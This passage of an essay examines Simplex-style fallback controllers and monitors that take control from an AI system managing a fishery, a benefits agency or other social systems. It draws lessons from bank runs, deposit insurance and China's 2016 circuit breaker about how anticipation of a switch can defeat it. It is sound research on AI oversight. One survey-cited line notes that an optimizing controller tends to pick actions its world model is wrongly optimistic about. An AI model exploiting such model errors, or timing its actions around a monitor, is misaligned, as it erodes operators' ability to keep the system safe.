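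Real data can fail a test of this type. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) derives upper bounds on sustainable production that depend only on the model's parameters, not on current stocks. Data for Chilean sea bass exceeded the bounds, while data for alfonsino, another commercial fish, stayed within them. The bird group and the village can use a test like this to learn that at least one of them must give way, but not to decide which one should.

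### Agreeing only on catastrophes

People who disagree about what makes a good society may still agree on what would be a disaster. A designer could therefore keep only the limits that everybody accepts. Having fewer limits makes the admissible set larger and an empty kernel less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues already propose something similar, a backup that has to satisfy only a smaller core of safety rules.

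Suppose the bird group and the village agree only that the stock must never fall below 200 tonnes, because they fear it would then collapse. They still have to choose a fallback. Closing the fishery works from any stock of at least 200 tonnes, but letting the village keep its minimum catch of 8 tonnes works only from 276 tonnes upwards. With that catch, a stock of 250 tonnes would shrink slowly and fall below 200 after about 54 years. The stock at which the monitor must switch therefore depends on the minimum catch, so leaving the minimum catch out of the agreement only moves the dispute to the choice of fallback. If the village has no other income, it may also regard closing the fishery as a catastrophe.

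A short list also protects less. With the floor at 200 tonnes, an AI system setting the catch could reduce the stock from 1,000 to 300 tonnes without triggering anything, and most of the seabirds might be gone by then. A short list may still be the best option available. Preventing a collapse is valuable even if the guarantee covers nothing else, but the guarantee does not mean that things will go well.

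### A legitimate procedure

If people can't agree on the limits, they may agree on a fair way to set them. Pickering and Persson propose a continuing exchange in which experts draw up boundaries and openly state the value judgements behind them, citizens contest those judgements, and governments negotiate the resulting targets. Others propose procedures for making value judgements within science itself, which Cairns sorts into two groups in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*. Under majoritarian proposals, scientists would use the values most widely held among the public, which they could often learn from existing surveys. Deliberative proposals include Zeynep Pamuk's "science courts", where a representative jury of citizens questions experts who argue for opposing answers, and then deliberates.

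Political procedures sometimes set a limit on a vast system. German government advisers named 2°C of warming as a "guard rail" in the 1990s, and governments formally accepted that figure in the Paris Agreement of 2015. By contrast, Pickering and Persson report that the planetary boundaries appeared in several drafts of United Nations decisions but not in the final text of the 2012 Rio summit or in the 2030 development agenda.

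A fair vote can still produce a set of limits that can't all be met. Suppose the bay could have a hatchery that releases 2 tonnes of young fish a year, and some residents object to hatchery fish. There are now three possible demands: a stock of at least 800 tonnes, a catch of at least 8 tonnes a year, and no hatchery. Any two can be met together, but not all three. With the hatchery, a stock of 800 tonnes gains 8.4 tonnes a year, which is enough for the catch. If three voters each support a different pair of demands and reject the third, every voter's position is consistent, yet each demand passes by two votes to one and the kernel of the winning set is empty. Social choice theorists call this kind of result a discursive dilemma.

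The town can avoid it by voting on whole packages that a model has shown to be possible. The procedure then depends on whoever builds the model, which brings back Biermann and Kim's worry about power moving to experts. The worry is less serious here because the experts rule out packages and the voters choose among the rest. But a modeller who underestimated growth would rule out packages that the bay could sustain.

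Bargaining inside a procedure can also weaken its results. Eisenack and colleagues model a fishery council in which scientists recommend a total catch and fishing firms push for more, at some cost to their reputation and time. If the recommendation is low enough to constrain the firms, cutting it by one tonne reduces the actual catch by only

kx/(1 + kx) tonnes,

where x is the stock and k is a constant that combines the firms' fishing costs with the cost of defying the scientists. Suppose this fraction is 0.8 when the stock is full. At a quarter of that stock it is 0.5. In the model, the scientists' advice therefore has least effect when fish are scarce. Supporters of such councils expect firms to comply better with limits they helped to negotiate, and the formula doesn't include that benefit.

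A procedure also has to allow its decisions to be revised, because values change. The safety proof for Simplex assumes that the admissible set stays fixed. Suppose the stock is 710 tonnes, the floor is 700, and the fallback is a fixed catch of 8 tonnes a year. If voters raise the floor to 720, the fishery is in an inadmissible state even though the stock has not changed. With a catch of 8 tonnes a year, the stock would need about 75 years to reach the new floor. Closing the fishery completely would get it there in about 15 months but would break the village's limit. A revision rule could avoid this by letting a new limit take effect only once the system is in the recoverable set for that limit.

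Developers have tried to settle contested norms for AI systems in similar ways. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two opinion groups, and the researchers based the chatbot's written principles on statements with broad support in both. This shows that ordinary people can help write norms for an AI system. But the selection favours points on which the groups already agree, so it offers little help with a dispute like the one over the bay, where somebody else settles any question left open.

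*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes other ways to handle disagreement. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a particular user's values, or reproduce the distribution of opinion in a population. Adapting to each user works well for a chatbot that talks to people separately. It can't work for an AI system that sets a catch quota or a road toll, because the bird group and the village share one stock of fish.

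### A veto for each group

A veto protects minorities better than a vote does. If every group can rule out the states it finds unacceptable, the admissible set contains only states that all of them accept, and no group has to live under limits set by others. Simplex can serve everyone if that set has a workable fallback. But in the bay, the bird group would rule out any stock below 800 tonnes, the village would rule out any catch below 8, and no fallback could meet both limits.

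They would then have to bargain, which does not always succeed. *A constraint-based framework to study rationality, competition and cooperation in fisheries* (2016) examines when competing fishing systems could reach an agreement. If both maximise profit, some agreements are acceptable to both when their viability thresholds are equal or nearly equal, but none are when the thresholds differ widely. If they maximise fishing capacity instead, any difference in thresholds rules out agreement.

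Groups that accept the same limits can also disagree about which states are safe. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes a hypothetical mayor and farmers' representative who accept the same limits for a lake and the neighbouring farms but interpret the observations differently. Each therefore computes a different viability kernel, and if the kernels don't overlap, the two have to negotiate. New measurements might resolve this kind of dispute, but they can't settle the village's question of how much a seabird is worth.

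A veto over policies leaves the existing policy in force. Suppose the boats already take 12 tonnes of fish a year from a bay where the stock never grows by more than 10 tonnes a year. The stock will eventually run out. A boat owner who can block any cut to the catch can ensure that outcome, and the veto does not protect people who will depend on the fish later.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on coordination among several agents, starts from unanimous consent but accepts that holdouts, strategic vetoes and urgent decisions may make unanimity impossible. An institution may then use a lower threshold, but it should admit that it is binding some people without their authorisation. The paper suggests comparing thresholds by delay, bargaining cost and the harm they distribute. Giving more weight to people with more at stake gives them a reason to exaggerate, as when a village that needs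 7 tonnes demands 9. The paper therefore asks for measures of exposure that others can audit.

### Early and late switches

The choice of limits also determines when control passes to the fallback. Suppose an AI system sets the catch in the bay, at up to 40 tonnes a year, and a monitor surveys the stock once a year. The fallback is a fixed catch of 8 tonnes. If the floor is 700, the monitor has to switch at any stock below about 732, because a catch of 40 tonnes could otherwise take the stock below the floor before the next survey. If the floor is 600, the monitor can wait until the stock falls to about 631. At a stock of 680, the monitor would therefore switch to the fallback if the floor were 700 but not if it were 600.

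Surveys also contain errors. If readings can be 5 per cent too high, a monitor that must never switch late has to switch at any reading below about 769. Suppose the true stock is 750, the survey is accurate that year, and the AI system would have allowed a catch of 20 tonnes. The stock would have ended the year at about 738, comfortably above the floor, but the monitor switches anyway and the boats lose 12 tonnes that the bay could have spared. Without the extra margin, a reading of 735 could mean a true stock of 700. A catch of 40 tonnes would then leave the stock at about 669, and the bird group bears the risk of such a late switch.

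A needless manoeuvre annoys the same F-16 pilot whom a late one would kill, so pilots could help the designers of Auto GCAS find a compromise that pilots would accept. In the bay, even if the bird group and the village both accept the floor, the village has little reason to accept a wide margin and the bird group has little reason to object to one.

Public health authorities faced a similar choice in 2009, when swine flu, a new strain of influenza, was spreading. The World Health Organization (WHO) had encouraged countries to prepare response plans that would take effect if a pandemic was declared. Cairns recounts that the WHO's 2003 guidelines described a pandemic as involving "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". The WHO removed this severity condition in May 2009 and declared a pandemic in June. The disease turned out to be mostly mild, and many people later considered the international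 response unnecessary. The WHO replied that it had changed a description, not a definition, but Cairns follows the Council of Europe in treating the change as a redefinition.

A switch that looks false in hindsight was not necessarily a mistake at the time, because nobody yet knew how dangerous the virus was. But the Director-General and an emergency committee of 15 experts, which met behind closed doors, decided how to balance the two errors. The assembly of member states met that May and discussed sharing viruses and vaccines, but not what should count as a pandemic.

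Cairns proposes dividing the work roughly as a legislature and a court do. The public would have a say in the definition, and experts would apply it to each outbreak without a new democratic process. For Simplex, this would mean letting a public procedure fix the admissible set and leaving the monitor to its operators. The bay example suggests that the procedure should also fix the safety margin, because the margin also determines who bears the harm from errors. Both the set and the margin would have to be fixed before an alarm. The WHO changed its wording in May, when the virus was already spreading and anyone who proposed a definition could see how it would classify the outbreak.

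## When people anticipate the switch

When a town sets its limits and safety margin in public before any alarm, everyone can predict when control will pass to the fallback. In the bay, a boat owner who expects the monitor to cut the catch after the next survey has good reason to land as much fish as possible before then. The rule may therefore cause the stock to reach the switching point sooner. The boat owner's reaction violates the fifth Simplex condition, that the system's dynamics do not depend on the switching rule. Economists have studied the same problem for decades in banks, where the fallback is to stop paying out.

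### A bank with 100 depositors

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) built the standard model of a bank run, and Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) works through it with numbers. Each of 100 depositors puts 1 into a bank. The bank buys assets that return 2 for every 1 invested if held to maturity, but only 1 if sold early. Twenty-five depositors will need cash early and 75 can wait. Nobody knows beforehand who will be in which group, and the bank can't check afterwards.

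The bank pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 who need cash early withdraw, it sells assets worth 32, the remaining 68 grow to 136, and the other 75 depositors get about 1.81 each. People who held the assets themselves would get 1 if they needed cash early and 2 if they didn't. The bank's offer is worth slightly less on average, 1.68 against 1.75, but cautious people prefer it because it gives them more if they need cash early.

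The same offer exposes the bank to a run. Paying everybody 1.28 would take 128, and the bank has only 100, so if everyone runs, about 78 people get their money and the rest get nothing. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait receives

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

This amount falls below 1.28 once f exceeds 0.5625, so a patient depositor who expects more than 56.25 per cent of the depositors to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. If everybody expects a run, everybody runs, but if everybody expects only the 25 to withdraw, only those 25 do.

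The bank has the same assets in both cases, and the same number of people need cash, so a full description of its state must include what depositors expect of one another, which doesn't appear on any balance sheet. Expectations can also change for poor reasons. Diamond says a false newspaper story could start a run even among readers who know it is false, because they may think others will act on it. He adds that a bank should have a large lobby, since passers-by might mistake a queue in the street for a run.

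### Suspending withdrawals

If the bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals and reopen when its assets mature, a patient depositor can be sure of about 1.81 by waiting, however many others try to withdraw. Nobody has a reason to run, so no run starts and the bank never has to suspend payments. In Simplex terms, the monitor counts withdrawals and the fallback is suspension. The rule works because depositors know about it. A bank that kept it secret could still save its remaining assets by suspending, but it would not prevent the run.

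The bank could also suspend later. If everyone it turns away shares equally in what is left, the formula gives these amounts:

| Bank suspends after | Later payment to each remaining depositor | Should a patient depositor join a run? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 withdrawals | 1.81 | No |
| 40 withdrawals | 1.63 | No |
| 50 withdrawals | 1.44 | No |
| 56 withdrawals | 1.29 | No |
| 60 withdrawals | 1.16 | Yes |
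| 70 withdrawals | 0.69 | Yes |

A bank is safe from panic if it will suspend withdrawals after the first 50, but not if it will wait until 60, even with the same assets and depositors. Moving the switch from 50 to 60 can therefore cause the withdrawals that the switch was meant to contain.

Suspension after 25 withdrawals works perfectly only if exactly 25 people need cash. If 40 need it, the bank turns 15 of them away. Those 15 will each receive more than 1.28 later, but in the model money is useless to them by then. The bank could have paid all 40 and still given the other 60 about 1.63 each, so the rule hurts the 15 without saving anyone from a loss.

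If the bank knew that no more than 40 people would ever need cash, it could set the limit at 40, pay everyone in need and leave no reason to run. But if as many as 60 people might need cash, no limit does both. A limit of 56 or less could turn away some people in need, and a higher one makes a run worth joining. Diamond concludes that when the need for cash varies enough, banks would sometimes have to suspend withdrawals, and depositors would want some other protection against panics.

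### Runs despite suspension

In the model, people can withdraw early at only one moment. *Bank runs and the suspension of deposit convertibility* (Engineer, 1989) added a further period and found that suspension may then fail to rule out a run. According to *Sunspot Panics, Information-Based Bank Runs and Suspension of Deposit Convertibility* (Skamnelos, 2001), this can happen even if the bank can change what it pays new withdrawers once it sees that too many people are withdrawing. A longer horizon might matter because someone who can do without the money today may need it next month, when a suspension could still be in force, and so has a reason to withdraw now.

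Skamnelos identifies another weakness of suspension, which arises when the bank's assets are risky and depositors receive news about them. A patient depositor who joins a run but arrives too late loses everything if there is no suspension, but keeps a claim on the bank's remaining assets if there is. Suspension therefore makes joining a run less risky, so milder bad news is enough to start one. In his model, suspension prevents runs caused by panic alone but makes the bank more vulnerable to runs that start with bad news.

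Both results assume that the bank will do what it has announced. Ennis and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, ask what a well-meaning government would do once a run had begun. They find that it would typically allow further withdrawals rather than freeze all the remaining deposits, because a freeze would seriously harm some people. Depositors who foresee this have more reason to run, so a policy that is best during a run can create the conditions for one.

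In Diamond's bank, if all 100 depositors queue in random order, only about 6 of the first 25 will need cash, and about 19 others who need it just as badly will still be waiting when the counter closes. Suppose the government feels sorry for them but can't tell them from the rest of the queue, so it keeps the counter open until 60 people have their money. Each of the other 40 then gets only 1.16. A depositor who expects this should run, even if the law requires payments to stop at 25.

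If officials could identify those 19 and pay only them, the bank would have paid 44 people. The other 56 would get 1.56 each, and a patient depositor would again do better to wait. So whether compassion undermines the fallback depends partly on whether anyone can verify need.

Argentina froze bank deposits on 1 December 2001, after they had fallen by more than a fifth since February. Depositors could still withdraw up to 1,000 pesos a month, and many went to court for more, citing illness or other urgent needs. By June 2003 the courts had awarded them more than 14 billion pesos.

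Ennis and Keister show that the share of depositors who join a run can come arbitrarily close to all of them. For Simplex, this means that people respond to the rule they expect operators to follow, which may differ from the published one. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the first protests, users had some reason to think protesting a withdrawal would work.

### China's circuit breaker

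Stock exchanges have the same kind of fallback, called a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices have moved by a set amount. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call it the standard regulatory tool against securities market runs, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. They also say that it is poorly understood and that the best way to set it is often unclear.

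China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by more than 5 per cent in a day, and for the rest of the day if the change exceeded 7 per cent.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5 per cent and trading paused. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7 per cent limit in seven minutes, and volumes rose to their highest of the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the full-day halt could stop them.

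The second collapse, on Thursday 7 January, was faster. The first halt began at 9:42 a.m., according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), so trading could resume at 9:57. Inquirer's *Chinese stock markets suspended for day after shares fall 7%* puts the final halt at 9:58. The market had been open for 29 minutes, including the 15-minute first halt. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, saying it had amplified volatility instead of having the expected effect.

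Traders call the pull of prices towards a trading-halt threshold the "magnet effect". A halt stops investors from selling if worse news arrives, so those who fear being locked in sell beforehand. Their sales lower the price and bring the halt closer, which gives others a reason to sell too.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose trading halts when the index has fallen 5 per cent, and fear of a halt sets in two points earlier, at 3 per cent. Every further point of decline then adds half a point of frightened selling. News that would justify a 4 per cent fall takes the index one point past the level where fear sets in, which adds half a point of decline. That half point adds another quarter, and so on until the fall reaches 5 per cent and trading stops. Without the rule, the index would have fallen 4 per cent and trading would have continued.

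Switching earlier, an engineer's natural remedy, also brings the fear forward. If the exchange lowers the threshold to 4 per cent, fear sets in at 2 per cent, and news worth only 3 per cent is enough to stop trading. The same arithmetic may explain why China's two thresholds were a bad combination. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was already down 5 per cent, the point at which fear of the 7 per cent halt begins. Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China's stock market today* also blamed this arrangement for the speed of the fall.

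In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compare a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, as prices approach the threshold, volatility and trading rise sharply, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt rises at an increasing rate. In an early version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) state that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

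The researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the American market was from its nearest threshold. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the distance shrank, broadly as the model predicts. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the few days when trading stopped. It is not conclusive, though, because a market comes near the threshold only when something has already gone wrong, and bad news also makes prices volatile.

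*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of Chinese stocks that hit their own upper daily price limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 per cent of the circuit-breaker threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment to news.

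The case against China's circuit breaker is weaker than the regulator's quick decision to drop it suggests, because it rests largely on two days in a market with other troubles. *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (Cendrowski, 2016) mentions concern about regulation and slowing growth that week. Share prices in Hong Kong, where the rule did not apply, had also fallen by 7 per cent since the start of the year. Not everyone who has analysed the minute-by-minute data accepts that there was a magnet effect.

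American experience also shows that a first halt need not lead to a second. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes after the market falls 7 per cent, again after 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day after 20 per cent. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, the market hit the first threshold four times in ten days but never the second. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

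Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction in the American market as it neared the threshold that month, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. In the model, however, a halt can make investors better or worse off overall. Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that normally fluctuate more, and triggers based on direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as on price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds that the magnet effect is weaker when volatility, rather than price, triggers the halt.

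### A recoverable set for people who know the rule

Engineers normally calculate the recoverable set first and then place the switching line inside it. In a social system, the line can change the set. Write ρ for the switching rule that people expect operators to follow, and φ_ρ(t; x) for the state that the system reaches after a time t if it starts at x, the fallback runs and people hold that expectation. The set that matters is then

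R_ρ = { x : φ_ρ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 },

and the rule must hand over control while the state is still in R_ρ. In other words, the states from which operators plan to switch must be recoverable given that people know the rule.

Designers therefore have to choose the rule and the set together. They can propose a rule, work out how people would respond, recalculate the set, and repeat until neither changes. This works in the made-up stock market, provided the exchange knows how much selling the fear of a halt will cause. If it wants to stay open for any news worth less than 5 per cent, it can set the threshold at 6 per cent. In the bank that suspends after 60 withdrawals, two responses are self-fulfilling, and a safety guarantee has to cover the worse one.

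The margin before the switching line must also allow for people rushing to act before the switch. In a market, it must cover the furthest investors could move prices between two checks when they expect a halt. On 7 January 2016, investors turned a 5 per cent loss into a 7 per cent one in only a minute or two. Measurements from calm days would have badly underestimated that speed.

People can also adapt to the fallback. The benefits agency had found one that worked, in which its AI system approves claims and 20 staff review all 1,500 weekly refusals. Suppose people learn that staff will review every refusal during an emergency, and 1,000 more people a week apply with doubtful claims. If the AI system refuses them all, the staff have 2,500 cases a week to review but time for only 2,000. The queue grows by 500 a week and reaches its limit of 20,000 after 40 weeks. The agency's original calculation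 was correct for claimants who didn't know about the fallback. With 25 staff, the agency could keep up with the extra cases.

Keeping the switching rule secret can remove a benefit of the rule as well as the harm. An exchange with a secret threshold might avoid some of the rush towards it, at least until the first halt gave traders a good idea of where it was. A bank with a secret suspension rule would lose the protection it gets from announcing the rule. Secrecy would also conflict with letting the public set the limits and the margin.

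It is hard to get reliable evidence of how people who know about a rule will respond to it before it is in force. Chen told Vereckey that regulators had designed circuit breakers largely by intuition and trial and error. The American version went through several changes to its index, threshold and halt length. China's regulator learned how investors would respond by introducing a circuit breaker in a live market, and abandoned it after four trading days.

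### Deposit insurance

Anticipation can also enlarge the recoverable set. Under deposit insurance, the government guarantees that depositors will receive what the bank promised, however many withdraw. In Diamond's example, that is 1.28 for anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 for anyone who waits. If all 100 depositors ran, the bank would owe 128 and have 100, and the government would have to provide the other 28. But depositors know they are covered, so those who don't need cash early have no reason to run. When only 25 people need cash, the guarantee therefore costs nothing, and the bank is recoverable even if all its depositors expect a panic.

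Insurance also helps the people whom suspension hurts. If 40 depositors need cash, all of them get it. The other 60 are due 108.8 in total, but the bank's remaining assets yield only 97.6, so the government pays the missing 11.2. Diamond explains that governments can make such a promise because they can raise taxes. A private insurer might fail in a run, or would have to hold so much cash that banks could no longer do their job. A law also commits the government in advance, which makes the promise more believable than one that officials can reconsider in a crisis.

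Experience supports the theory, but only for deposits that the guarantee covers. Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983 that the institutions in place since the Great Depression had prevented bank runs in the United States. In 2023, depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were above the insured limit.

Bankers anticipate the guarantee too. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that bankers may take excessive risks when their depositors are insured, because they know a risky investment won't set off a run. The guarantee then protects the bank against panic but makes its assets more likely to fail. Regulators have to supervise the bank's loans more closely, since insured depositors have little reason to do so.

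The benefits agency could similarly guarantee a provisional payment to anyone whose claim had waited more than four weeks. People who expected the AI system to go offline would then have less reason to apply early and add to the queue. The agency would need money set aside for those payments and a rule against using them to justify more staff cuts.

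## When the alarm says the model itself is wrong

China's circuit breaker worked as specified, but its designers had misjudged how investors would respond. An alarm that warned of such a misjudgement would differ from the original Simplex alarm, which warns that the advanced controller could soon take the system out of the recoverable set.

### Controller faults and model faults

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original design protects a physical system only against faults in the advanced controller. The paper adds protection against operating system crashes by restarting the whole computer from a read-only copy of its software, fast enough that the physical system is unaffected. Restarting can't correct a wrong model, because the computer would load the same model again.

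A model-failure alarm casts doubt on the recoverable set, because engineers calculated the set from the model. Model errors also come to light later than wrong commands. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that software can discard a wrong command before it reaches the brakes or the rudder. A model error shows only in what the system has already done, which nobody can undo.

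A capable advanced controller can make model errors more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of their actions, warns that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. A system that searches for the best predicted result will tend to pick actions its model is too optimistic about.

### An icy road

The car in the first example approached a wall at 20 m/s, and between two checks it could cover 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s. Its engineers relied on braking at 5 m/s² and set the switch at 54.35 m. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs 441/6 = 73.5 m to stop from 21 m/s, so the switch should come at 10.25 + 73.5 = 83.75 m. A fallback that takes over at 54.35 m is too late even if the car has not accelerated. From 20 m/s it needs about 66.7 m, and it hits the wall at 8.6 m/s.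 In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates for one more period first:

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Safe switching distance (m) | Worst-case speed at the wall with the original switch (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 83.75 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 120.5 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 230.75 | 18.8 |

*RISK* (2026), which examines attacks on industrial plants, calls a state "too late to recover" if the installed recovery procedure can no longer succeed from it by the time of detection. As in the wet-road example, a plant can end up in such a state even though its detection and recovery systems both work as intended.

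The monitor may also get no warning of the ice. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² slows the car just as well on this road as on a dry one, so the monitor can't detect the problem until the car tries to brake harder than 3 m/s², which may not happen until the fallback takes over. Similarly, a bank can learn little from years of ordinary withdrawals about how its depositors would behave in a panic.

### Planning for a range of roads

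If engineers allow for the ice by assuming braking of 3 m/s² everywhere, the fallback takes control 29.4 m earlier than necessary on a dry road, and the guarantee would still fail on a road that allows only 2 m/s².

Engineers can reduce the unnecessary margin by preparing several recoverable sets in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does this for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. The software divides the possible curves of the path into ranges and calculates a safe region for each. As the robot moves, the software estimates which ranges might apply soon and allows only states that are safe in all of them. A car could do the same with the table above, using 83.75 m if the road ahead might be wet or icy and 54.35 m if it is certainly dry.

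This depends on recognising the conditions correctly and having prepared for them. The robot's safe regions cover only the range of conditions fixed during design. Its equations also assume that it moves exactly as its controller commands, so they leave out wheel slip.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) proposes switching between specialised models, such as one for dry roads and one for slippery roads, and using a fallback while it is unclear which one applies. According to the paper, separating the components doesn't make the vehicle safe, and its developers would still have to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. The paper recommends testing with tyres the system has never encountered and with friction that changes gradually.

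The equivalent for a society would be one model for normal times and others for a panic, a boycott or a strike. Such models could be useful for events that have happened before. But an AI system's policies may provoke responses nobody has seen, and there would be no prepared model for those.

### Fallbacks that adapt

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, designed a fallback that continues to work after physical damage has changed the system. An earlier version from 2013, L1Simplex, covered a narrower class of failures. The real system follows

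ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where A and B are known, u is the control, and f is an unknown term that grows when something breaks. A monitor estimates f by comparing the system's actual motion with what the known part predicts. If the estimate exceeds what a healthy system could produce, the fallback takes over, as it does when the state is about to leave the recoverable set.

The fallback applies its usual control and subtracts the estimated disturbance. Wang and colleagues prove that the real state then stays within a distance ε of the path that an undamaged system would follow. They shrink the recoverable set by ε to allow for this. A circular set of radius 10 would shrink to radius 8 if ε were 2, and would disappear if the possible damage were large enough to raise ε to 10.

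In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft, a failure roughly tripled the disturbance, and the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of runs. In another simulation, damage to a cart's wheels increased friction while the cart was balancing a pole. The pole wobbled briefly and then settled.

The proof requires a known limit on how much any failure can change the system, a minimum time between failures, and sensors and actuators that keep working. Ice in effect violates the last condition, because even a controller that estimates the friction perfectly can get no more than 3 m/s² of deceleration from the brakes.

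The known limit has no obvious equivalent for a population. An AI system that set road tolls could measure how far traffic departed from its forecast and correct for the difference. But drivers might respond to the correction too, and the proof would require a limit on that response before anyone had observed it. The minimum time between failures is also doubtful for people, because one depositor's withdrawal can prompt the next within minutes.

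### Fallbacks that need fewer measurements

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with a failure of perception. A drone finds its position using a camera and a neural network that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The fallback uses only measurements that remain accurate, such as speed and tilt. It brings the drone into a recovery set where it can stay safe without the camera, for example on the ground in a field.

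The drone has to prepare for this in advance. At each step, the software plans a normal route and a fallback route that begin with the same command, so the fallback is still possible if the camera fails a moment later. In one simulation, the drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a path that would let it land on the far side. Another version, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, came down on the road.

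An alarm triggers the fallback, and the researchers calibrate it on recorded failures. If they accept a risk δ of a missed alarm and have n recorded failures, the system stays safe for the whole trip with a probability of at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D.

D measures how much the recorded failures differ from those in use. It is the largest difference between any event's probability under the recorded conditions and its probability in use. With δ = 0.05, n = 99 and D = 0, the system is safe with a probability of at least 94 per cent. If D is 0.3 instead, the guarantee falls to 64 per cent. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can set a tight limit on D without further assumptions.

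The method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the aircraft then taxied in rain, snow and darkness. With only 100 calibration runs and an accepted risk of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the trips on which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

In all these trials, the drone and the aircraft still moved as their models predicted, and the unexpected disturbances stayed within known limits. The method covers failures of perception but not changes in the system's dynamics. When an AI system's policies change how people behave, D may be large, because the failures in use come from people who have adapted since the calibration runs.

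### Acting before it is too late

Mitsch and Platzer prove a result about recovery from model violations. Their monitor checks whether the model allows the change between each pair of successive measurements. In the earlier toll example, the model implies that a $6 toll gives a queue of at most four minutes. A six-minute queue would prove the model wrong, but by then the city would already have broken its five-minute limit.

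The theorem states that the system would have remained safe if the fallback had acted from the state just before the violation. It also assumes that the system follows the model again once the fallback has acted. Both conditions are reasonable for a brief disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but much less plausible for drivers who have found a new route and keep using it.

Recent robotics research studies when to switch as a separate problem. The method in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) switches at the moment when recovery is feasible and offers the largest improvement over continuing. It excludes any moment after the system has lost its safety certificate, even if the system later returns to the certified region. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) calculates how long each certificate will last, but it assumes that the switch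 is instantaneous and that engineers have checked the fallback in advance against the possible switching states. A government that needs weeks to hire staff or pass an emergency law can't switch instantaneously.

*RESCUE* (2026) measured how often alarms come too late for robots controlled by AI models. In one set of 66 failed runs, 34 could have been saved at some point by either carrying on or taking a recovery action. The median last chance to save a run came at step 64 of 220, and alarms often came after that chance had passed. Neither response would have worked at any point in the other 32 runs.

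### Rival explanations

The driver on the icy road doesn't have to know whether the brakes deliver 3 m/s² or 2, because braking is the right response either way. In other systems, the right response depends on which new model is true. *Restorative Control and the Limits of Safe Model Discrimination* (2026) shows that for some pairs of rival models, no single course of action guarantees a safe return under both. Considering more models can't help, because the same course of action would still have to work for that pair.

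Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims that the benefits agency receives each week use a new wording. They could all be genuine, because an advice centre has published a template, or they could all come from fraudsters. The agency may refuse at most 200 valid claims a week. Suppose also that it may pay at most 200 false ones. It must then refuse at most 200 of the new claims if they are genuine, but at least 800 if they are false. No number satisfies both limits, so the agency can't decide what to do from an alarm that indicates only a change in behaviour.

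The agency could have its 20 staff investigate. It could also pay all 1,000 claimants provisionally and reclaim the money from anyone who turned out to be ineligible. Paying would then be acceptable under both explanations, provided that fraudsters could be made to repay. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) studies the same choice for systems with dwindling resources. The controller can identify the true situation or take steps that make the same recovery work in several situations. In the paper's experiments, planning with such steps improved recovery while keeping the risk of failure to no more than 10 per cent in every situation considered. The improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced those steps with others that used the same amount of resources but left the situations needing different recoveries.

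### A backup with weaker assumptions

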